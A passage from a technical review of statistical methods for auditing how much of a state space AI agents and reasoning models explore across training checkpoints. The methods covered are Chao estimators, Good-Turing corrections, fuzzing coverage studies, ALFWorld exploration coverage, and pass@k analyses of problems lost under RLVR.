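S is the number of distinct states in the sample, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If a sample contains 100 distinct states, with 20 seen once and 5 seen twice, Chao1 adds 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 unseen states, for an estimated total of 140.

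The formula comes from a lower bound. Let F₀, F₁ and F₂ be the expected numbers of states seen zero times, once and twice:

F₀ = Σ (1 − p)ⁿ

F₁ = n Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

F₂ = ½n(n − 1) Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of the squares, then gives

F₀ ≥ [(n − 1)/n] × F₁² / (2F₂)

The two sides are equal only if every state is equally likely. The more unequal the probabilities, the more unseen states Chao1 can leave out.

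A missing mass of 2% could be spread over forty states or forty million. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that Chao therefore considered a single best guess of the total unreasonable and proposed a lower bound instead.

For example, suppose an agent makes 210 visits. There are 100 common states, each with two expected visits, and 10,000 rare states that share the other ten expected visits. On average, the agent will visit about 97 different states, 37 of them once and 27 twice. Chao1 estimates that there are about 122 states in total, when there are 10,100. Good-Turing puts the probability that the next visit is to a new state at 37/210, or about 18%, which is correct.

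In the StateCraft data, 890 states appeared once and 530 appeared twice. The Chao1 estimate of the total is therefore 5,615 + 890²/1,060, or about 6,362 states, so the explorer seems to have found 88% of them. But it opened fewer than a tenth of the folders in the average session.

Part of the reason is that Chao1 covers only the states this explorer could reach, given how it chooses actions and its limit of 300 actions per run. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app flaw that appears only when the battery is low. If a testing tool can't simulate a low battery, no statistics from its tests will cover that flaw. Similarly, Chao1 would leave out a folder that the explorer had no way to open.

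But unreachable folders probably explain only some of the gap. The explorer opened about 1% of the folders at the seventh level, so it could presumably have opened many of the others. Those folders were more likely to be rarely visited than unreachable, and Chao1 is least reliable when many states are rarely visited. The two percentages also count different things, because the 5,615 states include dialog boxes and come from many file systems. Venturoli and colleagues caution that their estimate does not show that the explorer covered every reachable state, and that visits within a run depend on one another.

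### When an agent stays where it is

That dependence matters because both formulas assume independent observations. In the StateCraft data, only 47.7% of actions changed the state, so most actions left the explorer in the same state.

Rare states look less rare when the agent stays in them for more than one step. If the agent had paused for one extra step in ten of the states it saw once, the earlier sample of 100 states would have 10 states seen once and 15 seen twice. Chao1 would fall from 140 to 103, although the agent had visited the same states.

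*Next-token functional estimation* (2026) constructs an extreme case, a process in which every state occurs at least twice in a row. Only the first and last states in the record can appear just once, because the record may cut their runs short. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore at most 2/n, even if the process has visited almost none of its possible states.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, analyse a milder case. At each step, an agent stays in its state with probability 1 − p and otherwise jumps to one of k equally likely states. After the first observation, a state can appear exactly once in the sample only if the agent jumped to it, so the Good-Turing estimate averages at most about p. But if k is much larger than the sample size n, the sample misses most of the states. With p at most ¼ and k large enough, the true missing mass averages at least ¾, so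 the estimate is too low by at least ½ on average.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps among 10,000 states, jumping with probability p = ¼ at each step. It visits about 250 states, which leaves 97.5% of the probability unseen. A state appears exactly once when the agent jumps to it and jumps away on the next step. This happens at about one step in sixteen, so the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability is about 6%. Both percentages stay the same with 100,000 steps among a million states. A longer record helps only once it is long compared with the number of states.

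Pananjady and colleagues propose a correction called windowed Good-Turing, or WingIt. For each step i, it ignores all steps less than τ away and checks whether the state at i occurs at any of the remaining steps. The estimate is the share of steps whose state does not recur in this check. With τ = 1, this is ordinary Good-Turing. In the example above, a window of τ = 20 gives about 97%, because the agent almost never stays in one state for 20 steps.

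The window has to be somewhat longer than the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps it takes for the agent's position to stop depending on where it started. The mean squared error is then at most on the order of the mixing time divided by n, up to a logarithmic factor. With a mixing time of 100, ten thousand steps give an estimate about as accurate as 100 independent observations would.

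In simulations with p = ½, the error fell as the sample grew for a window of 8 but stayed constant for windows of 1 and 4. When the mixing time is unknown, the researchers calculate how much of the last third of the record consists of states absent from the first third, then choose the smallest window whose estimate from the first third roughly matches. This worked well for chains that moved often, but it needed much longer records when the agent stayed put nine times out of ten.

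### Counting by episode

An audit can often avoid choosing a window. A frozen checkpoint does not learn between episodes, and the environment resets, so separate episodes are independent even though the steps within them are not. The auditor can leave out one episode at a time and compute the share of its steps in states that no other episode visited. If the episodes have equal lengths, the average of these shares is an unbiased estimate of the missing mass for a sample one episode smaller.

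Suppose the agent in the fork spends two steps in each state instead of one, and one of 100 episodes goes left. No state appears exactly once, so the ordinary Good-Turing estimate is zero. If we instead leave out one episode at a time, eight of the left-hand episode's ten steps are in states that no other episode visited. The other 99 episodes contribute no such steps, so the estimate is 8 out of 1,000 steps, or 0.8%.

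For the number of states, the auditor counts the episodes that contain each state and ignores repeat visits. A version of Chao's formula called Chao2 uses these counts:

Ŝ = S + [(m − 1)/m] × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Here m is the number of episodes, Q₁ the number of states found in exactly one episode and Q₂ the number found in exactly two. Pauses no longer affect the result, but Chao2 is still a lower bound and misses many rare states.

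Changing the unit could matter for StateCraft. When counted by steps, each action has an 890 in 586,210 chance of reaching a new state, or 0.46 new states in a run of 300 actions. Counting by runs can only raise this figure, because it adds the states that one run visited several times and no other run visited. The twenty runs of a session also share a file system, so an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about file systems in general should treat the whole session as the unit.

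### Evidence from software fuzzing

Software testers have tried these methods on a large scale. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs in other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating the parts of a program that an input exercises as species. If a long test has found no bug, the chance that the next input exercises a new part of the program is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a detectable bug. In a first evaluation, on six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as testing went on.

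In a 2023 study, Liyanage and colleagues got less encouraging results from seven estimators of the total amount of reachable code, including Chao2. On five small programs, where they could run the fuzzer until it found nothing more, the estimates started too low. Later, all but one of the estimators overshot by at most 15% on average before approaching the true value.

On six real programs, the estimates repeatedly predicted what the researchers call false peaks. The table shows the average number of basic blocks (short stretches of code) for the video program ffmpeg.

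| Fuzzing time | Blocks covered | Chao2 estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13,900 | 13,975 |
| 3 hours | 15,087 | 16,011 |
| 1 day | 15,296 | 17,237 |
| 1 week | 22,555 | 31,047 |

After a day, the fuzzer had covered 89% of what it could reach, according to the Chao2 estimate, but after a week it had covered 31% more than the estimated total. For gif2png, an image converter, the estimate after a day equalled the 486 blocks already covered, but the fuzzer went on to cover 506.

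Estimates can also be too high. For jasper, another image program, Chao2 gave an estimate of 11,213 blocks after 15 minutes and 4,585 after a week. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that existing estimators are often unstable and too high. The researchers fitted six families of probability distribution to data from seven programs, but the best-fitting family gave no more accurate totals. An auditor therefore can't rely on Chao's formula as a strict minimum in practice, although it is a lower bound in theory.

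*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report, published before the experiments were run, so it contains a plan but no results. The researchers plan to generate 100 large programs whose reachable code they know and check whether the estimates' 90% confidence intervals contain the true total. They will also vary the sampling unit on real programs, for example from 15 minutes of fuzzing to 60, because a reliable estimate should hardly change. They cite a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues of a related testing problem, in which estimates did depend on the unit. An auditor can run a similar check by grouping episodes in fives and recalculating the estimate.

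Fuzzers themselves may cause part of the trouble in fuzzing. Many keep the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them, so the probabilities change during the test. One proposal is to trust an estimate only when the number of elements seen exactly once is no larger than the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this rule. The StateCraft data would not yet meet it, with 890 elements seen once and 530 seen twice.

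A frozen checkpoint doesn't adapt in this way, so an audit should avoid that source of error. But uneven probabilities are still enough to ruin an estimate of the total, so the missing mass is a better quantity to report for each checkpoint.

### How many rollouts a claim of absence needs

Venturoli and colleagues compared their explorer with one that clicked at random places on the screen. The random clicker never reached the fifth level in 24 runs. If its true rate had been the main explorer's 18.3%, the probability of this would have been 0.817²⁴, or 0.8%, so it almost certainly reaches that level less often than the main explorer. It may still reach the level sometimes, because a clicker with a rate of 11% would fail in all 24 runs about 6% of the time.

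In the fork example, 299 episodes in which the option never appeared were enough to rule out a rate of 1% or more. Ruling out a rate of q or more takes roughly 3/q such episodes, because the chance of missing the option in m episodes, (1 − q)ᵐ, has then fallen to about 5%.

Checking many states at once requires stronger evidence for each one. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of error for each of 5,615 states could wrongly declare hundreds of them abandoned. Dividing the 5% by the number of states keeps the risk of even one such error below 5%, whether or not visits to different states are related.

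| Rate to rule out | Episodes for one option | Episodes for 5,615 states |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 227 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,158 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,624 |

Checking thousands of states takes only about four times as many episodes as checking one, whereas dividing the threshold by ten requires ten times as many.

These numbers concern only the late checkpoint, but to claim that visits have declined, the auditor also needs enough visits from the early one. Suppose both checkpoints run the same number of episodes and visit a state equally often. Each episode containing a visit is then equally likely to come from either checkpoint, so the probability that t such episodes all come from the early one is at most 1/2ᵗ. For one episode this is 50%, so it is little evidence of a decline if the early checkpoint reached a state once and the late one never did. For five episodes it is 3%. An auditor searching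 through 5,615 states needs 17 such episodes for a state to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%.

A second batch of rollouts lets the auditor test with fewer episodes. The auditor can use the first batch to pick, say, ten states that seem to have disappeared, then run both checkpoints again and test only those ten. The correction then covers ten states instead of 5,615, so visits in eight early episodes and no late ones are enough for each state, and 528 late episodes with no visits to any of the ten rule out a visit rate of 1% for all of them.

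## Language-model agents in text environments

A language-model agent in a text environment reads a description of its surroundings, writes a command such as "open fridge 1", and reads the result. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that many researchers use, a typical task is to find a mug, cool it in the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. The agent usually has no label for its current state comparable to the path that an automated explorer can use to identify a folder in a file system.

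### What counts as a state

The number of states an agent visits in ALFWorld depends on what counts as a state. A state could be the simulator's hidden record of where everything is, which containers are open and what the agent is holding. It could also be the observation string, the message the agent receives after a command, or a fact the agent has found out, such as where the mug is.

Strings are the easiest thing to count. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses them in place of the state because the full state is often inaccessible or takes a different form in each environment.

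This can go wrong in the mug task. Suppose the agent opens the fridge and gets a message that it opens the fridge and sees an egg inside. It walks to the countertop and back, and gets a message that it arrives at the fridge, which is open and has an egg in it. The kitchen is in the same state both times, but the messages count as two strings. If the agent then checks its inventory, that adds a third string, although nothing has moved.

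Other changes leave the string unchanged. Suppose the agent carries the mug to the coffee machine and reads that there is nothing on the machine. It then goes to the fridge, cools the mug and returns. It reads the same message, because the message describes the coffee machine and not what the agent is holding. But putting the mug down completes the task only on the second visit. This is the aliasing problem from MiniGrid. ALFWorld also returns "Nothing happens." for every failed command, so ten different mistakes in ten places add only one string.

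The auditor should at least record which game each string came from. Lei and colleagues removed duplicate strings from their data but kept repeated messages about heating, cooling or cleaning an object if the messages came from different episodes, since the same sentence can describe different outcomes. For free text, *STAPO* (2026) groups observations by similarity instead of exact match. This could merge two differently worded messages about an open fridge, but a loose threshold might also merge messages about an open fridge with messages about a closed one.

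*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) lists facts that could help with the decision in each of 1,800 web tasks and counts how many the agent has seen by the time it commits to an action. In 226 of the tasks, the first page already shows every listed fact, so the count cannot distinguish between agents.

### A list of things to find

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces exploration checkpoint coverage, the share of items on a list that an agent finds. The items are called checkpoints, which here does not mean saved copies of a network. If the list for a house has 40 items and the agent finds 10, its coverage is 25%.

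A program builds the list from the environment's internal state. It collects the places an agent can reach, the objects there and the actions they allow, such as opening a drawer. It then removes duplicates and irrelevant items. A place counts as found when the agent receives its description, and an object when it appears in a message after the agent interacts with or examines something. An action counts when the agent carries it out successfully. The program checks these by matching strings, so no language model has to judge the results.

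Ye and colleagues told agents to explore three environments for at most 100 steps each, without giving them a task. Besides ALFWorld, they used ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, and TextCraft, where agents make items from hidden recipes. They tested two open-weight models before and after training on ordinary tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones.

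| Model and environment | Coverage before | Coverage after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 19.3% | 11.2% | 36.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 32.1% | 15.4% | 63.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TextCraft | 15.2% | 11.3% | 50.8 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 35.5% | 32.8% | 19.2 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 29.3% | 12.9% | 87.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, TextCraft | 20.6% | 10.8% | 21.9 | 14.5 |

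Coverage fell in all six cases, but in five of them the trained agent also stopped sooner. In one ALFWorld bedroom, a task-trained agent wrote "done" after its first look around and found nothing on the list. An agent that had also practised exploring spent 49 steps there and found 87% of the list. The task-trained agent had only worked towards assigned goals, so it may have stopped because it had no goal, rather than because it had lost the ability to open drawers. An auditor could reduce this ambiguity by ignoring "done" and running every agent for the same number of steps.

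The narrower agents were much better at their tasks. Average success across the three environments rose from 24.9% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.4% to 73.9% for Qwen3-4B. But this improvement did not require losing coverage. When Ye and colleagues mixed in one exploration attempt, rewarded by coverage, for every five task attempts, success was slightly higher still, at 70.9% and 77.2%. In failed episodes, 63.4% of the task-trained agent's actions were repeats, compared with 24.9% for the agent with mixed training.

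To test whether the exploration was useful, the researchers gave each explorer's notes to the original Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025, found 89.5% of the items on average, and its notes raised success by 8.6 percentage points. Notes from each open-weight model lowered average success, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Qwen3-4B's notes did less harm after task training than before, although its coverage had fallen. Among poor explorers, coverage is therefore a weak predictor of how useful the exploration is.

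*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) lists the rules in each environment's program and measures what share of them the player triggers. People triggered 92.5% on average, and five language models triggered between 69.3% and 82.5%. For all five models, triggering more rules correlated with better scores in a later test, but the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.40), and one was not statistically significant.

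### States on successful paths

A list of visited states counts a drawer the agent needed the same as a drawer it opened for no reason. The successful-path coverage ratio, from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, is meant to distinguish the two. It is the number of distinct states on at least one successful trajectory divided by the number of distinct states the agent visited in all its rollouts.

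Chen and colleagues used it in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. Both environments show the agent the whole grid as text, which avoids most of the trouble with strings in ALFWorld. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with SPA, which first uses records of the model's own play to train it to describe the current state and predict the next one. Multiplying each ratio by the number of distinct states gives the number of those states on successful paths.

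| Environment and training | Distinct states | On a successful path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary | 40 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Sokoban, SPA | 25 | 12 | 0.480 |
| FrozenLake, ordinary | 32 | 9 | 0.281 |
| FrozenLake, SPA | 23 | 18 | 0.783 |

With SPA, the agents reached about twice as many states on successful paths and far fewer elsewhere. A plain count would combine the two and suggest only that the agents explored less. Their action sequences also differed more from one another, so they had not settled on one solution.

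However, the ratio tends to rise with the success rate, regardless of how much the agent explores. An agent that succeeds every time has a ratio of 1 by definition, even if it always takes the same route. The ratio also counts detours on successful trajectories as useful. If the agent opens eight empty cabinets before it finds the mug and completes the task, all eight count. An auditor should therefore report the number of states on successful paths and the success rate alongside the ratio.

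### New observations within an episode

Other researchers count new strings within an episode and use the count in training. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the agent credit for each observation it has not yet seen in that episode (*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*). Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead subtract a small penalty for each repeat (*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*).

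Dupty and colleagues prove that, for episodes of a fixed length, the smallest penalty goes with the most distinct observations. Take an episode with L observations, of which D repeat an earlier one. Every observation is either new or a repeat, so L − D of them are distinct. If each repeat costs γ, the total penalty is

γD = γ(L − number of distinct observations)

With L fixed, the agent can reduce the penalty only by seeing more distinct observations. Giving credit for new observations produces the same ranking, because the total credit is the number of distinct observations minus one, as the first observation earns none.

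The ranking can fail when episodes differ in length. An agent that stops after three observations without a repeat receives no penalty, while one that sees 40 distinct observations out of 50 receives a penalty of 10γ. Yang and colleagues divide their credit by the number of steps, so it also measures the rate of discovery rather than the total.

The number of repeats also limits the entropy of the observations in the episode:

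ln L − [(D + 1)/L] ln(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ ln(L − D)

With 51 observations and 10 repeats, the entropy is between 3.41 and 3.71 nats, or 30 to 41 effective observations. It is lowest when all 10 repeats are the same message, such as "Nothing happens."

The program clears its memory of observations when a new episode begins, so none of this requires the agent to visit different places in different episodes. In the fork, no episode repeats a state, so neither an agent that always goes right nor one that alternates between left and right is penalized, although the first visits only five states and the second visits nine. Dupty and colleagues note that their result does not extend to entropy across episodes.

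To test the penalty, they trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, one with the penalty and one without. Both copies played the same games in the same order. The table gives averages over the training rollouts from the ten updates ending at each point in training.

| Training update | Distinct observations, no penalty | Distinct observations, penalty | Steps per episode, no penalty | Steps per episode, penalty |
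|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.5 | 17.6 | 47.1 | 47.3 |
| 50 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 35.2 |

With the penalty, the number of distinct observations fell from 21.6 to 18.8 between updates 50 and 100. This looks like ordinary narrowing, since successful episodes end early and training success rose from 20.7% to 49.3% over the same period. The share of repeated observations also kept falling, from 51.5% to 40.7%.

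After 100 updates, both agents ran the same 128 episodes in familiar scenes. The agent with the penalty visited 6.2 locations per episode and succeeded in 57.8% of episodes, while the other visited 4.7 and succeeded in 39.1%. These figures come from one training run per setting.

Seeing more does not always bring an agent closer to success, though. Yang and colleagues paired failed ALFWorld attempts, resumed each from where it had stopped after 50 steps, and allowed 25 more. Of the 246 attempts with higher coverage, 11 (4.47%) then succeeded, compared with 8 (3.25%) of the 246 with lower coverage, a difference that could easily be chance. *DORA Explorer* (2026) likewise reports a method that substantially increased distinct observations in ALFWorld, but success remained low.

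Yang and colleagues use coverage only when every attempt at a task has failed, because GRPO then has no better attempt to reinforce. In ALFWorld, this raised GRPO's success rate from 72.8% to 74.5%, while using coverage all the time lowered it to 68.3%. With a second algorithm, GiGPO, both versions helped, the restricted one slightly more.

### What each measure would catch

The fork shows how the three measures differ in an audit. Suppose only the right corridor leads to success, the list contains all nine states, and the auditor pools many episodes from each checkpoint.

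| Checkpoint | Listed states found | Successful-path ratio | Distinct states per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left in half of episodes | 9 of 9 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Always right | 5 of 9 | 1.00 | 5 |

Only the list shows that the later checkpoint no longer visits the left corridor, and it names the four missing states. The ratio rises, which suggests that the agent has improved, and that reading is reasonable while the left corridor is useless. If a new task put the goal on the left, that corridor would matter most, but checkpoint A's visits to it do not raise the ratio.

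An auditor needs to pool episodes here, because a single episode finds five of the nine states at either checkpoint. Ye and colleagues report average coverage for single sessions, which would miss this kind of loss. The auditor can use their lists to calculate how often each checkpoint finds each item.

A list can also miss things that nobody thought to include. The program that Ye and colleagues use is unlikely to overlook a drawer, but its filter may remove objects that would matter only for some other purpose. The list also doesn't cover strategies. An agent may still find every item after it switches from searching the drawers before the countertop to always searching the countertop first.

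If the environment's internal state is unavailable, an auditor could build the list from observations collected by explorers. Lei and colleagues used such observations to create training goals, and in ScienceWorld a random explorer led to a higher success rate (55.5%) than a language model did (52.6%). They suggest that language models explore less widely because they favour things that resemble human tasks. A list built from a language model's visits could therefore omit the same places that the audited agent neglects.

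### Whether task training reduced coverage

Training for task reward lowered exploration checkpoint coverage in every comparison by Ye and colleagues. In the experiment by Dupty and colleagues, the agent without the penalty saw slightly more distinct observations per episode as training went on. The two results are compatible because the agent in the Dupty experiment always had a task. An agent may search a house well when it needs a mug but stop at once when told to explore.

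*Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, moved to the next page of results, went back or returned to the home page. These browsing actions made up about 0.1% of the actions in human demonstrations and none of the actions of a model trained to imitate demonstrations. They made up 0.11% and 0.35% of actions under two methods that added reinforcement learning. The model did almost no browsing after imitation training, so an audit that began at that point would not find any browsing that reinforcement learning had removed. To learn whether the model had ever browsed, the auditor would also have to run the original model, from before imitation training.

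None of these studies compared coverage in fresh rollouts from a series of saved checkpoints. Ye and colleagues came closest, measuring coverage once before training and once after. Dupty and colleagues tested their agents every 25 updates but reported only success rates from those tests, and their coverage figures for different stages come from training rollouts. Chen and colleagues tracked pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) throughout training but reported the successful-path ratio only for finished runs.

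With language-model agents, an auditor can ask for the missing behaviour instead of running a restart test. Lei and colleagues train agents by showing them a target observation and rewarding them when they produce it. An auditor could choose an observation that the early checkpoint often reached and the late one no longer does, then ask both checkpoints to reach it from the same start. As with a restart test, a lost ability is likely only if the early checkpoint succeeds and the late one fails. Even then, the late one may have reached the same state through a command that produces different wording. Before using a target, Lei and colleagues replay the original commands three times and keep it only if the same observation appears every time. An auditor should do the same, so that a failure caused by an unpredictable environment is not mistaken for a lost ability.

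## Reasoning models and solutions lost between checkpoints

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, as Nie defines it in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026). An auditor can't count these states because there are too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different texts of only ten tokens, and an answer may run to thousands.

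The support, meaning the set of texts a model could produce, also can't show which solutions were lost between checkpoints. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text stays possible whatever training does. Researchers therefore count problems instead of texts, checking which ones a checkpoint can solve at least once in many attempts.

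Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each training problem several times, often eight. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section, the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts fail.

### Pass@k and its estimator

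If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256 is 0.99. If that chance drops to 0.05%, pass@256 falls to 0.12, while single-attempt accuracy, pass@1, falls by less than two percentage points. The model can still solve the problem, but 256 attempts will usually fail to show it. Even 8,192 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.04%, at 95% confidence.

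The auditor doesn't know p, but can sample n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The standard unbiased estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain only failures. Any k of the n attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so averaging over all the groups gives the right answer on average.

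Suppose one of four attempts is correct and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain the correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting c/n = ¼ into the formula for pass@k would give 0.44. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

### Problems lost and gained

Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, science, code, logic and factual questions, with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per problem in the main comparisons. The trained models kept 93 to 99% of the problems that the originals could solve. At most 2% of the problems that a trained model solved were ones that the original had not solved. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's counts.

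| Trained model | Problems lost | Problems gained | Lost, out of those the original solved | Gained, out of those it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 163 | 36 | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 175 | 48 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| AceReason-7B | 56 | 28 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 86 | 26 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| AceReason-14B | 23 | 8 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 23 | 16 | 0.9% | 3.5% |

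Losses outnumber gains in every row. If training had changed nothing, sampling noise would produce about as many gains as losses, so a gap like 175 losses to 48 gains points to a real decline, though a gap of 23 to 16 could easily be chance. But the original models had solved at least three times as many problems as they had missed, so far more problems could be lost than gained. Four of the six models gained a larger share of the missed problems than they lost of the solved ones.

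The total can also stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. On a LiveBench language task with 50 problems, AceReason-7B and the model it was trained from each solved 12 (24.0%), but only ten of these were the same, so training lost two and gained two. The share lost, the same measure used earlier for abandoned corridors, is 2 out of 12, or 17%. To tell whether such changes are more than noise, an auditor would need to know how many attempts succeeded on each of the four problems whose results changed.

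Training most clearly improved reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems in one attempt and the original model solved 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the original model solved 40%.

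### Entries and exits during training

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems as they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes (epochs) through the training problems. They gave the original model and six later checkpoints 256 attempts at each of 976 test problems. The original model solved 711 and missed 265.

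At epoch 2, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the original had missed. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them and had lost 152 of the 711 that the original could solve, a net loss of 114 problems. However, 134 of the initially unsolved problems had been solvable at one or more checkpoints.

Some of these changes are noise. As with visits to a folder, one success in the later sample and none in the earlier one is weak evidence of a change, while five against none is much stronger evidence. Of the 70 entries at epoch 2, 27 had at least two correct attempts and three had at least five. Of the 152 losses at epoch 20, 91 had at least two correct attempts by the original model and 32 had at least five. The losses are therefore better established than the entries.

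Chen and colleagues add that 68 problems were solvable at two or more checkpoints in a row, which a single lucky attempt can't explain. But this could also happen without any improvement, if the original model's 256 attempts happened to miss a problem it could solve. A problem with a constant 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 46% chance of going unsolved in those 256 attempts, and then a 29% chance of being solved at both of the next two checkpoints. Sampling the original model a second time would show how many problems "enter" without any training.

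Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a different run. On an olympiad benchmark, the checkpoint at step 30 had gained 13 problems and lost 22. The checkpoint at step 300 had gained 5 and lost 61.

### Why rare solutions disappear

Chen and colleagues explain the losses by asking how much pass@k can still improve. Its slope with respect to p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is ⅛. Once one in eight attempts succeeds, further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's most common answers more common. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

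To test this explanation, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed. GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, so they used a method that makes every wrong answer less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones. This raised pass@256 above the original model's level on both benchmarks they tested.

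This is the study's best evidence that RLVR can expand coverage, but eight failures don't show that a problem is unsolvable. Eight attempts at a problem with a pass@256 of 0.90 will all fail 93% of the time, so part of the gain may come from making rare successes more common.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, identifies the problems at risk as those the original model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92.3% of the time. GRPO then has nothing to reinforce, while updates for easier problems change the same weights. The agents with a state coverage gap lost skills in much the same way, before they could practise them.

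Zhou's remedy is to penalise the model for departing from the original model on problems where the original failed all eight attempts. Across three training runs, this gave higher pass@1 and higher coverage at high k than ordinary GRPO.

### What the two sides agree on

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes a debate over whether RLVR only reweights what the original model could already do or whether prolonged training extends the model's abilities. ProRL comes from researchers who hold the second view. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, found that ProRL lost more problems than it gained overall but kept a clear lead on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts they tried.

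Other results are also mixed. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO training, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it originally could, but newly solved 5.4%. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), GRPO raised one small model's pass@256 on 90 competition problems from 57.8% to 60.0%, a gain of two problems. Training with guidance from a teacher raised it to 70.0%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model whose coverage grew on BoxNet, a planning task, and shrank on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after the same training.

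Both sides can accept that RLVR makes single attempts more reliable, that the original model sometimes scores higher than the trained one at high k, and that the outcome depends on the model, the training data and the test. They disagree mainly about what counts as a new ability. If a solution's probability rises from one in a million to one in twenty, the gain is useful, but training may only have amplified a method the model already had. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* argues that reweighting existing strategies can produce both growth and shrinkage. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) also treats a crossover as a shift of probability between problems, not as proof of a fixed ceiling.

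Pass@k can't settle the disagreement, because no finite sample can show that the original probability of a solution was zero. An auditor can still report which problems changed between solved and unsolved, and at what number of attempts.

### Lucky answers and sampling settings

Most checkers grade only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly would have a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a chance of over 99.9% in 8,192. A real model's guesses are less evenly spread, but luck still matters more as the number of attempts grows.

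The original model may also solve more problems by luck, because its answers vary more. Wu and colleagues found that the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 nats in ProRL's original model to 0.66 in ProRL, while the average entropy of individual tokens rose slightly. Some of the "lost" problems may therefore be ones that the original model solved only by guessing. A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and Wu and colleagues note that RLVR looks better on this measure.

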